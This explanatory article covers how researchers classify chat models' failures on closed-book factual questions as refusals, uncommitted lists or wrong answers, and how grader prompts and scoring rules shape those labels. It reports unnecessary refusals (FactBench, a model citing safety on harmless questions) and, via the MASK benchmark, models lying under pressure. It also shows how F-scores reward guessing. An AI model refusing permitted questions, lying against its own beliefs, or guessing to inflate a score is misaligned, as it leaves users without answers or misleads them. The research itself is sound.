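# Refusals, multiple-answer responses and wrong answers: how the errors of chat language models on factual questions are classified and what the split shows

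## Three ways of failing to answer a factual question

Chat language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in ordinary prose. Many of those questions have a single right answer, such as a date, a name or a number. A model that misses the right answer has usually declined to answer, offered several candidates without choosing between them, or stated something false. Researchers count these outcomes separately because they harm users to different degrees, and because a developer can reduce one simply by increasing another.

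The distinction is easiest to see with closed-book questions, which a model must answer from what it learned in training, without a search engine or supplied text. Test makers pair each question with a gold answer, which a grader (a person or, more often, another language model) compares with the response. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 such questions, each written to have one indisputable answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 after removing near-duplicates and faulty questions. One of the remaining questions is about the day, month and year the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born, and its gold answer is June 24, 1896.

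Here are five invented responses to that question.

| Kind of response | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | Mohammed Racim was born on June 24, 1896. |
| Refusal | I don't know Mohammed Racim's exact date of birth. |
| Multiple-answer response | It was either June 24, 1896 or July 4, 1897. I can't tell which. |
| Wrong answer | Mohammed Racim was born on March 12, 1898. |
| Wrong answer, cautiously worded | I'm not certain, but I believe he was born on March 12, 1898. You may want to check. |

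The multiple-answer response includes the right date but does not answer the question, because the model never chooses between the two dates. If it had said June 24 was more likely, it would have committed to the correct answer. The cautiously worded response is still a wrong answer, because the model commits to a date that contradicts the gold answer.

Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, does not distinguish between the last four rows of the table, so it can hide large differences between models. In Haas and colleagues' results, two small models from 2025, GPT 5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both scored 10.2%, or 102 right answers in 1,000. But GPT 5 Nano gave about 320 wrong answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about 738. The remaining responses, 578 for GPT 5 Nano and 160 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, were refusals or uncommitted lists, which this benchmark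 groups together as "not attempted".

Accuracy given attempted, which is correct answers divided by correct plus wrong answers, was 24.2% for GPT 5 Nano and 12.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The wrong share of failures, which is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, was about 36% for GPT 5 Nano and about 82% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When GPT 5 Nano failed, it usually withheld an answer.

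### What each failure costs the user

A user who gets a refusal has to spend time looking elsewhere and may also be annoyed. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models word their refusals, cites experiments in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than responses that informed or redirected them.

A refusal may also withhold a right answer, which is a less visible drawback. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence scores, like those of real models, separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. To reduce errors to 5% by declining whenever confidence was low, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers.

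After a multiple-answer response, the user still has to check which answer is right. This is quick with two dates for Racim, but a list of six is hardly better than a refusal. If the true date is not on the list, the response misleads the user.

The danger of a wrong answer is that someone may believe it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers and the models' explanations. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) asked participants to judge whether model outputs were right, wrong or evasive, or to say they were unsure. The tasks ranged from sums and anagrams to geography and science. Participants often accepted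 wrong outputs as right, and the researchers found the models safe to use only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. The study tested models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier, but this result reflects a weakness in the human readers.

A wrong answer may also remove doubt that the user would otherwise have kept. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice become less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. The model in those experiments answered almost every question incorrectly, so participants would have done better to suspend judgment than to follow its advice.

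Cautious wording can sometimes limit the harm from a wrong answer, but in practice it is a weak signal of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge gives readers some reason for doubt, but the absence of one is little reassurance.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or part of a word, given the question and what it has written so far. The software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random, weighted by those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete.

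Suppose that after the words "Racim was born on June" a model assigns a 40% probability to "24", the correct day, and 15% to "14", and splits the rest among other days. On average, four runs in ten will give the right day. Someone who reads only one run sees a date but not its probability. "I don't know" is also a possible output with its own probability, and training can make it more or less likely.

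The same model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Developers can turn down the randomness in how the model picks words, so that it always takes the most likely one. This removes most of the variation, but the most likely word may still be false, and the model's underlying probabilities stay the same.

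A label such as "refusal" or "wrong answer" therefore applies to a single response, since a model that declines the Racim question today may state a false date tomorrow. Because responses vary, researchers can also gauge a model's confidence from its responses by asking the same question repeatedly. Wei and colleagues put each question to a model 100 times and counted how often it gave its most frequent answer.

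### Not knowing and not being willing

A model may also respond to the Racim question with a policy refusal, such as "I can't share personal details such as dates of birth." It treats the request as disallowed or risky, though it may assign the correct date a probability near 1. An ordinary refusal, as the term is used in the table above, by contrast reports a lack of knowledge.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built pairs of matched requests to separate refusals caused by missing knowledge from refusals made for safety. One template asks how to find somebody's phone number. If the person is fictional, there is nothing to know. If the person is real and the number is sensitive, the reason to refuse is that the number should not be shared, but the refusals in both cases have similar wording.

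A refusal is easier to classify when the model gives a reason. Li and colleagues sort refusals by whether the model says it is unable to answer, cites its rules, objects on ethical grounds or gives no reason. In the last case, the reader has to guess why it refused. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals into 16 categories, grouped under "cannot" and "should not". The "cannot" group includes questions about events later than the training data, facts that nobody knows, and obscure facts missing from the training data. The researchers gave up on making the categories mutually exclusive because a refusal can belong to both groups, as when a model that cannot draw is asked for a graphic image.

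Policy refusals occur in tests of factual knowledge. *FactBench* (2024), a factuality benchmark built on prompts from everyday use, found that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined close to 10% of its hardest prompts. Manual inspection showed that the model's reason was invalid in a quarter of its refusals. Of these unnecessary refusals, 49% came from a perceived risk of misinformation and 29% concerned ethical or legal queries. The refusal rate therefore does not measure how well the model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

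### Calibration and honesty

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, stating 90% confidence in 50 of its answers and 40% confidence in the other 50. If it is well calibrated, about 45 of the answers given with 90% confidence and about 20 of those given with 40% confidence will be right. If only 30 of the 50 answers given with 90% confidence are right, the model is overconfident in that group, because its accuracy there is only 60%.

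Calibration describes a batch of answers, so a well-calibrated model can still be useless for spotting individual errors. Yona and colleagues describe a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a reader can't use its scores to tell which answers are wrong. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

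*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reduces the field's many definitions of honesty to self-knowledge (a model recognises what it knows and what it does not) and self-expression (it faithfully conveys what it knows). For short factual questions a narrower definition is enough: a model is honest under uncertainty if it claims no more than its own confidence supports. Confidence here can be measured as how likely the model is to repeat the same answer, rather than give a conflicting one, when asked again. Honesty in this sense differs from calibration, which compares the model's confidence with the facts.

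Correctness and honesty are separate properties of an answer. If a model gave March 12, 1898 as Racim's birthday in 95 runs out of 100, and stated it without qualification, it would be wrong but honest, because its words would match its confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge would fix them. If a model gave June 24, 1896 in only 20 runs out of 100, with the other 80 scattered over other dates, but said that June 24 was beyond doubt, the date would be right and the claim of certainty dishonest. The multiple-answer response in the table could be honest if the model's runs split between those two dates.

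Good calibration does not guarantee honesty either. A model could add "I'm about 60% sure" to every answer and be right 60% of the time, while its actual confidence ranged from 20% to 95% depending on the question. Its stated confidence would be calibrated overall but misleading on many individual questions. To detect this, researchers measure what *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls faithful calibration, which is how closely the decisiveness of a sentence matches the model's own confidence in it. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that without an instruction to express uncertainty, models worded their answers decisively whatever their internal confidence. Faithful calibration is stricter than the narrow definition of honesty because it also penalizes a model for saying it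 doesn't know a date that it would give correctly every time.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between lies and factual errors. Ren and colleagues put a model in a setting that rewards a false statement about some fact, then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms and take a consistent reply as the model's belief. A model is accurate when its belief matches the truth, and it lies when its statement contradicts its belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). These figures describe models under pressure to deceive, so they do not estimate how often wrong answers to plain questions, such as one about a birthday, are lies. They do show that a high score for facts is not evidence of honesty. Researchers still dispute whether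 language models have beliefs in the human sense, and Ren and colleagues avoid the question by defining belief through consistency of response.

### Labels in published studies

Published schemes label these outcomes differently, and none is standard. Wei and colleagues grade responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Zhou and colleagues use correct, incorrect and avoidant, where "avoidant" covers refusals for lack of knowledge, refusals on ethical grounds, and irrelevant text that does not answer the question. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) instructs models to return the tag "UNANSWERED" when they decline, and uses a grader to catch refusals without the tag. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests questions about supplied text, has six mutually exclusive categories, including "missed refusal" for an attempt at an unanswerable question. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing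 for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses only two classes and groups refusals with false statements, because its aim is to surface correct answers and neither provides one.

Papers differ in what they mean by the same term and in how they classify the same response. In Haas and colleagues' results, the column headed "hedged" counts responses that were not attempted, whereas in *Wrong with Confidence* a hedged answer is an attempted answer in cautious words. "Hallucination" often means any false statement, but Yona and colleagues reserve it for confident errors, so by their definition the cautiously worded date of March 12, 1898 is not a hallucination. *SimpleQA Verified*, which Yona co-wrote, grades that same response as incorrect. The original SimpleQA instructions treat a list like the two dates for Racim as incorrect, while the revised ones treat it as not attempted.

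## How graders decide which category a response belongs to

A language model that grades responses only compares two pieces of text, so it doesn't need to know anything about Mohammed Racim. It follows written instructions, called a prompt, so the boundaries between the categories depend on the prompt's wording. Changing a line or two can reclassify a wrong answer as a question that the model being graded "did not attempt".

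### The SimpleQA rules

Wei and colleagues printed the full SimpleQA grading prompt in their paper, and several later benchmarks have adapted it. The prompt defines three grades. A correct response contains the whole gold answer and nothing that contradicts it. An incorrect response contains at least one statement that contradicts the gold answer, even if the wording is tentative. A response counts as not attempted if it leaves out some or all of the gold answer but contradicts none of it.

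Much of the prompt consists of sample responses to one question, which asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. The gold answer is Malia and Sasha. The table paraphrases some of these samples and gives their grades in the original prompt and in the revision Haas and colleagues wrote for SimpleQA Verified.

| Sample response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'd have to check. | Correct | Correct |
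| Malia. | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| One is Malia, but I don't remember the other. | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan. | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia. | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| I don't know their names, but he has three children. | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| I can't answer without the web, but he has two children. | Not attempted | Not attempted |
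| It may be James, but please check. | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Which Obama do you mean? | Not attempted | Not attempted |

Hedging doesn't change the grade in these samples. The first response is correct although the model is unsure, and the guess of James is incorrect although the model tells the user to check it. Another example in the paper is a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, with Wout Weghorst as the gold answer. If a model firmly names Weghorst, then says it thinks Virgil van Dijk scored too but isn't totally sure, the response is graded incorrect, even though the doubt applies only to the wrong name.

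"Malia" and "One is Malia" receive different grades even though both supply the same half of the gold answer. Presumably the bare name implies that the answer is complete, while the longer response shows that it is not. In the two responses that mention a number of children, both models decline to give the names, but one gives a false number, so its response is graded as a wrong answer instead of a refusal.

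For questions about quantities, the original prompt required an answer to be right to the last significant figure of the gold answer. If a paper has 120k citations, then 115k and 124k are correct, because both round to 120k, while 113k and 100k are incorrect. "Around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted, because they are treated as neither confirming nor contradicting the gold answer. Adding "around" therefore changes the grade of 100k from incorrect to not attempted. The revised prompt keeps this rule.

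Under the prompt, a response may misspell a name if it clearly refers to the same person, and it may leave out whatever the question implies, such as "California" after "San Francisco". One sample, included to show that units are optional, accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres, which conflicts with the rule that numbers must match to the last significant figure.

### What SimpleQA Verified changed

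Haas and colleagues looked for responses that received unstable grades under the original prompt. They collected responses from several models and ran the grader ten times on each at a temperature of 2.0. Temperature controls the randomness in choosing each token, so at this high setting a grader that only slightly favours one grade will often return another. The researchers then read the responses on which the ten grades disagreed most and found four recurring patterns.

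Some responses gave the gold answer but contradicted a detail in the question. When asked who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until May 1950. Other responses gave a number close to the gold answer. One model worked out that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour, when the gold answer was 200. For both kinds of response, the grades differed on whether the answer was right.

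In the other two patterns, they disagreed about whether the model had attempted an answer. In one, the model claimed that the information does not exist or is hard to find. For example, a model asked for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988, replied that it could not find him in the major football databases and that he might have played at a lower level. The other pattern was the soft refusal. A model was asked how many years Burt, a character in the television series *Severance*, had worked in his department. The gold answer is seven, but the model replied that the show gives no exact number, though he had clearly been there a very long time.

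The revised prompt, which grew from 963 words to 1,124, instructs the grader to judge only the part of a response that directly answers the question, and to ignore extra information and corrections unless they contradict the gold answer. Under this rule, the response in the Assam case counts as correct. A response can also be graded "correct" despite containing false information, for example if it gives Racim's correct birthday but adds a false birthplace.

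For quantities, Haas and colleagues replaced the general rule about significant figures with an accepted range written into each gold answer. Counts up to 50 and inherently exact quantities must match exactly. Quantities from 51 to 10,000 generally have a margin of about 1%, and larger ones about 5%. An answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 used to count as incorrect because it was 46 short of the gold figure, but it now counts as correct. The answer of 180 stars an hour would still fall outside a 1% margin around 200.

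The new ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5% to 58.4%. A difference of a point or two between models graded under different rules may therefore come from the rules.

The change in the fifth row of the table matters most for multiple-answer responses. The revised prompt moves the list of possible pairs of children from the incorrect samples to the not-attempted ones, with an added remark that the model isn't sure which pair is right. Under the new rule, a model may mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one as the most likely, and the grader then judges that one. If the model never commits, the response counts as not attempted.

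A response such as "Probably July 4, 1897, though it could be June 24, 1896" is therefore incorrect, even though it includes Racim's real birthday. "Malia, Sasha and Susan" is also still incorrect under the new rule, because joining the names with "and" asserts all three.

Haas and colleagues wanted to prevent models from benefiting from listing guesses in the hope that one is right. The old rule already graded such lists as incorrect, but graders presumably applied it inconsistently. Such a list contains the gold answer, and the old rule for correct responses permitted "hedging and guessing", so a grader might sometimes have accepted it. The new rule should give the same result every time. It is also milder, because a list of candidates now gets the same grade as an admission of ignorance, which helps the model wherever wrong answers lower the score.

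The revised prompt also leaves unclear how to grade a list that omits the right answer. If a model says that Racim was born on either July 4, 1897 or May 2, 1899, both of which are wrong, the rule for lists counts the response as not attempted because it commits to neither date. But a not-attempted response is supposed to contain nothing that contradicts the gold answer, and both dates contradict it. The prompt's only sample list includes the right answer, so it doesn't show graders which rule to follow here.

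### Partly right answers and unsure graders

A response can also be right but less precise than the question required. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) added a grade for such responses. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and it grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model says it isn't certain of the value without checking a source, the response is graded as not attempted.

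The partial grade does not apply to identifiers, so a model that gives version 1.5 of a software library when the gold answer is 1.5.0 is incorrect. A response can also be only partially correct because it has more detail than the gold answer, as when a model gives a company's profit as "28.1 million" dollars and the gold answer is 28 million. But elsewhere the same prompt counts 100.2 million as correct for a gold answer of 100 million, so a grader could defend either grade for such responses.

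AA-Omniscience handles lists of candidates differently from SimpleQA Verified, though the results can look the same. One sample question is about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the gold answer is Carl Ginet. The sample response begins with an admission of not knowing, then suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Jackson and colleagues grade this as not attempted because of the admission. Their prompt reserves that grade for responses that refuse, omit the answer, ask for more context or tools, or explicitly admit ignorance.

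A bare "Goldman or Ginet" contains no admission of not knowing, and the prompt has no rule for it. A response such as "I don't know, but it could have been Goldman" might well be graded as not attempted in AA-Omniscience. Under either SimpleQA prompt, it would probably be graded as incorrect, like the response that suggested James. The two benchmarks can therefore give different error rates for the same model, even if every grader follows its instructions perfectly.

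Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, added a different fourth grade. FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of their test suite, has 2,104 questions based on what many users want to know. Its grader can return correct, incorrect, not attempted or "unknown", which means that the grader cannot determine whether the response matches the gold answer. A model could answer with full confidence and still get an "unknown", for example by using an unfamiliar name for the right place. Cheng and colleagues found that the extra option made the grader more accurate, perhaps because forced choices had been causing some of its errors.

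### Unclear refusals and their reasons

The *Severance* reply claims that the show gives no exact number, which is false if the gold answer of seven is right. But the claim doesn't contradict that answer, and Haas and colleagues want graders to treat such evasions as not attempted. They added samples to show this, including one in which a model says it cannot find any information about Obama's children. A statement that Obama has no children still counts as incorrect. The *Severance* reply may be worse for a user than "I don't know", because someone who believes it has no reason to keep looking.

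Other responses both refuse and answer. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models 900 questions about images that did not contain enough information to answer them. A grading model labelled each response as an attempted answer, a refusal for lack of evidence, a refusal for safety, or a refusal without a clear reason. A separate flag marked any response that combined refusal language with a substantive attempt to answer.

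Between 0.8% and 9.1% of the original models' responses carried this flag, depending on the model and its instructions. After some kinds of further training, the share reached 33.2%. These rates come from questions about pictures and may not hold for questions like the one about Racim's birthday, though the method applies to both. A scheme with only one label per response would have hidden the problem.

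*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, defines refusals more narrowly, as responses in which the model explicitly declines and provides no substantive information. By this definition, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of open-ended questions in nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o's refusals came mainly in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2%). A response that declines to name a diagnosis but discusses likely causes would not count as a refusal, so the definition may partly explain the low rates.

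Most factual benchmarks do not classify refusals by reason. Under the SimpleQA rules, a policy refusal is graded as not attempted, as is "I don't know", because neither response gives or contradicts the gold answer. *HealMed* similarly notes that its own figures may reflect model providers' policies as well as the models' behaviour.

Researchers who want to know why a model refused usually have to read the responses or instruct a grader to sort them. *In ChatGPT We Trust?* (2023) sorted ChatGPT's refusals by hand into four groups: the information was not mentioned, the question was inappropriate, the answer depended on circumstances, or the model lacked the knowledge. In one example, ChatGPT declined to answer a multiple-choice question because it rejected every option. If ChatGPT was mistaken about the options, that refusal is closer to a wrong answer than to an admission of ignorance.

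A model can also refuse without giving a reason, or give a wrong one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models Suresh and colleagues tested, refused 34.7% of the questions when given no added instructions. It cited a lack of evidence in 24.4% of all its responses and gave no clear reason in another 10.2%. When told to refuse only dangerous requests, it cited safety in up to 2.4% of its responses, although all the questions were harmless.

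*RefusalBench*, whose questions come with supplied text, also grades the reason a model gives for refusing. On one of its two test sets, GPT-4o refused 88.4% of the time, but 34.2% of its responses were "wrong refusals", in which it misidentified what was wrong with the question or the text. Counting refusals alone would greatly overstate GPT-4o's ability to identify these problems.

### Searching for phrases

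Some researchers identify refusals without a grader, by searching for typical phrases. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* used seven, including "don't know", "cannot" and "unable". A manual check showed that the search slightly overcounted refusals, because ordinary answers can contain the same words. For example, one question was about Puff Daddy's song "Can't Hold Me Down", and the search would count an answer that repeats the title as a refusal.

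The search also misses refusals. Of the four not-attempted samples in the original SimpleQA prompt, only two contain any of the seven phrases. The other two are a request for more context and a response that names only Malia. In the revised prompt, the search would catch three samples out of seven. It would also mistake the response about three children, an incorrect answer that contains "don't know", for a refusal. The samples were deliberately varied, so the search should do better on everyday responses. But its errors don't affect all models equally, because a model that refuses in roundabout language will seem to refuse less often than one that refuses bluntly.

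Extracting answers by their wording is no easier. Roy, Khatua and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked GPT-4 to answer and explain questions from the United States medical licensing exam. They used phrases such as "correct answer is" to identify the option it chose. This worked for about 80% of the responses, and the researchers had to read the rest themselves.

A more dependable method is to fix the form of a refusal in advance. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, models give either a brief answer or the tag "UNANSWERED", so a search for that exact string cannot mistake a song title for a refusal. But this format leaves little room for multiple-answer responses, because a model that might otherwise give two dates for Racim has to pick one or decline.

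### Error analyses with other categories

None of the schemes described so far counts multiple-answer responses separately, and published error analyses tend to put them in another category. *FactNet* (2026), which tests models on facts from a large multilingual database, sorts closed-book responses into correct, hallucinated and refused, with no category for a response that gives two dates without choosing between them. GPT-4o refused 2.8% of the questions and Qwen-2.5 refused 2.5%. In 34% of the false answers, the model confused related entities with similar names. In 28% it substituted one date for another, such as a death date for a birth date, and in 24% it got the value wrong but the unit right.

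*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word "refusal", but more broadly. The researchers adapted the original SimpleQA prompt, renamed the not-attempted grade and dropped those responses from their analysis. Their "refusals" therefore include requests for clarification and vague numbers, while responses that list several answers without choosing one stay in the data as incorrect. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) has categories called "refuses to answer" and "two competing", but they describe how a model responds to a question over many repeated runs, so a single response cannot belong to them.

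Roy and colleagues come closer to recording multiple answers. GPT-4 chose the wrong option on 919 of the 5,072 exam questions for which they had responses, and they recruited 44 medical experts to label the errors in 300 of those wrong answers. One of their seven error categories covers responses in which GPT-4 considers several options correct. The sample contains only responses in which GPT-4 picked a wrong option, so this category describes faulty reasoning behind a wrong answer and can't show how often the model left a question undecided.

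In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and separated two ways of not answering. "No conclusion" means the model wrote something but gave no definitive answer. "No response" means the output was blank because of a technical error or a content filter. The table shows the results for six of the models, converted from percentages to numbers of questions.

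| Model | Correct | Incorrect | No conclusion | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 57 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude 4 | 49 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49 | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 47 | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 40 | 15 | 3 | 15 |

GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 had the same accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5. Technical errors caused the 15 blanks in the last column for Gemini 2.0, so they aren't evidence of what the model knows or how careful it is. If the researchers had counted them as refusals, Gemini 2.0 would have looked like the most cautious model in the table, although it withheld a conclusion only three times.

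"No conclusion" covers more than refusals, because a response that narrowed the options to two and stopped there would also fit the definition. It was the right response to seven questions in one exam, which depended on results from an earlier question that the models never saw. McGee and colleagues still counted "no conclusion" as incorrect when they calculated accuracy.

### How reliable the grades are

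Spot checks suggest that graders follow their instructions well. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 from each category, and disagreed with the grader on two. Tan and colleagues used a different grading model, Llama 3.1 70B, and found one disagreement in 300. But such samples probably contain few of the awkward responses that Haas and colleagues had to search for, so the checks provide little evidence of how well graders handle lists, soft refusals and half-answers.

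The grader did less well in another check by Wei and colleagues. To test the quality of their questions, they had a person answer 1,000 of them and ran the grader on the answers. It marked 56 answers as incorrect, but the researchers found that 15 of those were right. The grader had rejected only about 1.6% of the right answers, but more than a quarter of its "incorrect" grades were mistakes.

This happens because the person was nearly always right, so the grader's own mistakes had a large effect on the measured error rate. The same rate of grading mistakes would hardly matter for a model that gets half the questions wrong, but it matters more for strong models and for small categories. If a model declines 1% of the questions, a handful of misgraded responses can double or halve its refusal rate.

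The choice of grading model also matters. Jackson and colleagues compared four candidates with human grading and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with people more closely than GPT-5 did. When they repeated the whole test ten times for a sample of models, overall scores barely moved, though a grader that made the same mistake every time would produce equally stable scores.

Cheng and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each response three times, and they average the grades to reduce random variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also one of the models under test, so it might favour its own answers. To check this, the researchers compared it with a panel of three models from different companies, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking of the tested models stayed the same. This is good evidence that the grader does not distort the ranking, but weaker evidence about the split between wrong answers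 and refusals, because that split could shift for every model without changing the ranking.

Even a perfect grader will misclassify some responses if the gold answers contain mistakes. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. For some of these, reputable sources contradict each other, as they do on the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. McGee and colleagues checked the exam questions that at most one of their 15 models had answered correctly, and found that the official answer key was wrong on two of them. Until they corrected the key, correct responses to those two questions were graded "incorrect".

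### When two answers are the right response

Some of the faulty questions in SimpleQA have more than one right answer. For instance, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. If the gold answer is 2014, a response that gives only that year is graded correct, but one that gives both years may be graded incorrect, because the grader may treat 2015 like the extra name in "Malia, Sasha and Susan".

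Asking whether both answers can be true at once helps a grader tell such a response from a failure to choose. Racim was born only once, so a response that gives two birth dates reflects uncertainty about the facts. The question "Who won the 100 metres at the 2016 Olympics?" has two correct answers because it doesn't specify the men's race, which Usain Bolt won, or the women's, which Elaine Thompson won. A response that gives both names and says which race each athlete won is a full answer. Asking which race the user means is also reasonable, though under the SimpleQA rules it would get the same grade as "I don't know".

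Test makers try to keep out questions that could have more than one right answer. Wei and colleagues told their question writers not to ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, and to ask for the city or the company instead. Jackson and colleagues' software changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Haas and colleagues removed 101 questions with non-numerical answers because they were ambiguous or had conflicting sources.

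The problem is harder for FACTS Parametric, because its questions reflect what people actually look up and can be as terse as "kevin abstract hometown". Three people checked each question and its answer against a list of requirements, including that only one answer could be right. This filtering makes grading fairer, but it also removes most of the cases where a good response would contain two answers. Chatbot users don't filter their questions this way, so a model that had learned from such tests to always name a single winner of the 100 metres would serve them badly despite scoring well.

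## How the scoring of each category rewards or discourages guessing

A benchmark scores a model by assigning points to each grade, and those points determine whether an unsure model gains by guessing. The calculations below assume that the model is well calibrated.

Suppose the question about Mohammed Racim asks only for his birth year. A model gives 1896 a probability of 0.45, 1897 a probability of 0.40 and 1898 the remaining 0.15. It can answer 1896, refuse, or reply "1896 or 1897". Each of these responses is the best one under some scoring rule.

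### The price of a wrong answer

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer minus p, where p is the penalty. If q is the model's confidence in its best answer, giving that answer earns on average

q − p(1 − q)

points. This beats the 0 points for a refusal whenever q is greater than p/(1 + p).

Plain accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so the confidence threshold is 0 and any chance of being right justifies an answer. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 0.5, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 0.9. For the model that is 45% sure of 1896, the expected score for giving that answer is 0.45 points under plain accuracy, −0.10 with a penalty of 1 and −4.50 with a penalty of 9. It should guess in the first case and refuse in the other two.

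Wei and colleagues suggested this kind of score for SimpleQA and admitted that the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. With a penalty of 9, a model's total is positive only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right, which none of the models they tested in 2024 achieved.

### The F-score

The headline number for both SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified is a different one, the F-score. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy given attempted, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. If a test has N questions and a model attempts A of them and gets C right, the two figures are C/N and C/A, and their harmonic mean is

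F = 2C/(N + A).

If the model guesses on a question it has been refusing, A rises by 1, and C rises by 1 with probability q. The expected score becomes 2(C + q)/(N + A + 1). Cross-multiplying shows that this is higher than the old score exactly when q is greater than C/(N + A), which is F/2.

Because F cannot exceed 1, the threshold is never above 0.5. Wei and colleagues, who credit Adam Kalai with spotting the problem, warned that the F-score always rewards a guess more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold is usually much lower, and it is lower for models with lower scores. A model with an F-score of 0.30 gains from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right, so the weakest models have the most to gain from guessing. Answering 1896 would raise the score of any model whose F-score is below 0.90.

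Guessing can raise a model's F-score even when most of the guesses are wrong. A model that attempts 400 questions out of 1,000 and gets 200 right has an F-score of 28.6%. If it then guesses on 300 of the questions it had refused and gets 60 right, its F-score rises to 30.6%, although its wrong answers more than double, from 200 to 440.

Wei and colleagues give an example of two models with similar F-scores but very different error rates. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets only 19% of all questions right, but 80% of those it attempts, has roughly the same F-score. The first model gives wrong answers to 70% of the questions and the second to about 5%.

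### The Omniscience Index and the wrong share of failures

AA-Omniscience has a headline score with a fixed penalty of 1. Jackson and colleagues define the Omniscience Index as

100(c − i)/(c + p + i + a),

where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of questions not attempted. In this formula p is the number of partially correct answers and has nothing to do with the penalty. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model gains by answering when it is more than 50% sure.

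Partially correct answers count only in the index's denominator, so they score the same as refusals. For example, "25" would help a user who needs a rough figure for the heating value of coal coke, but it scores no higher than "I don't know".

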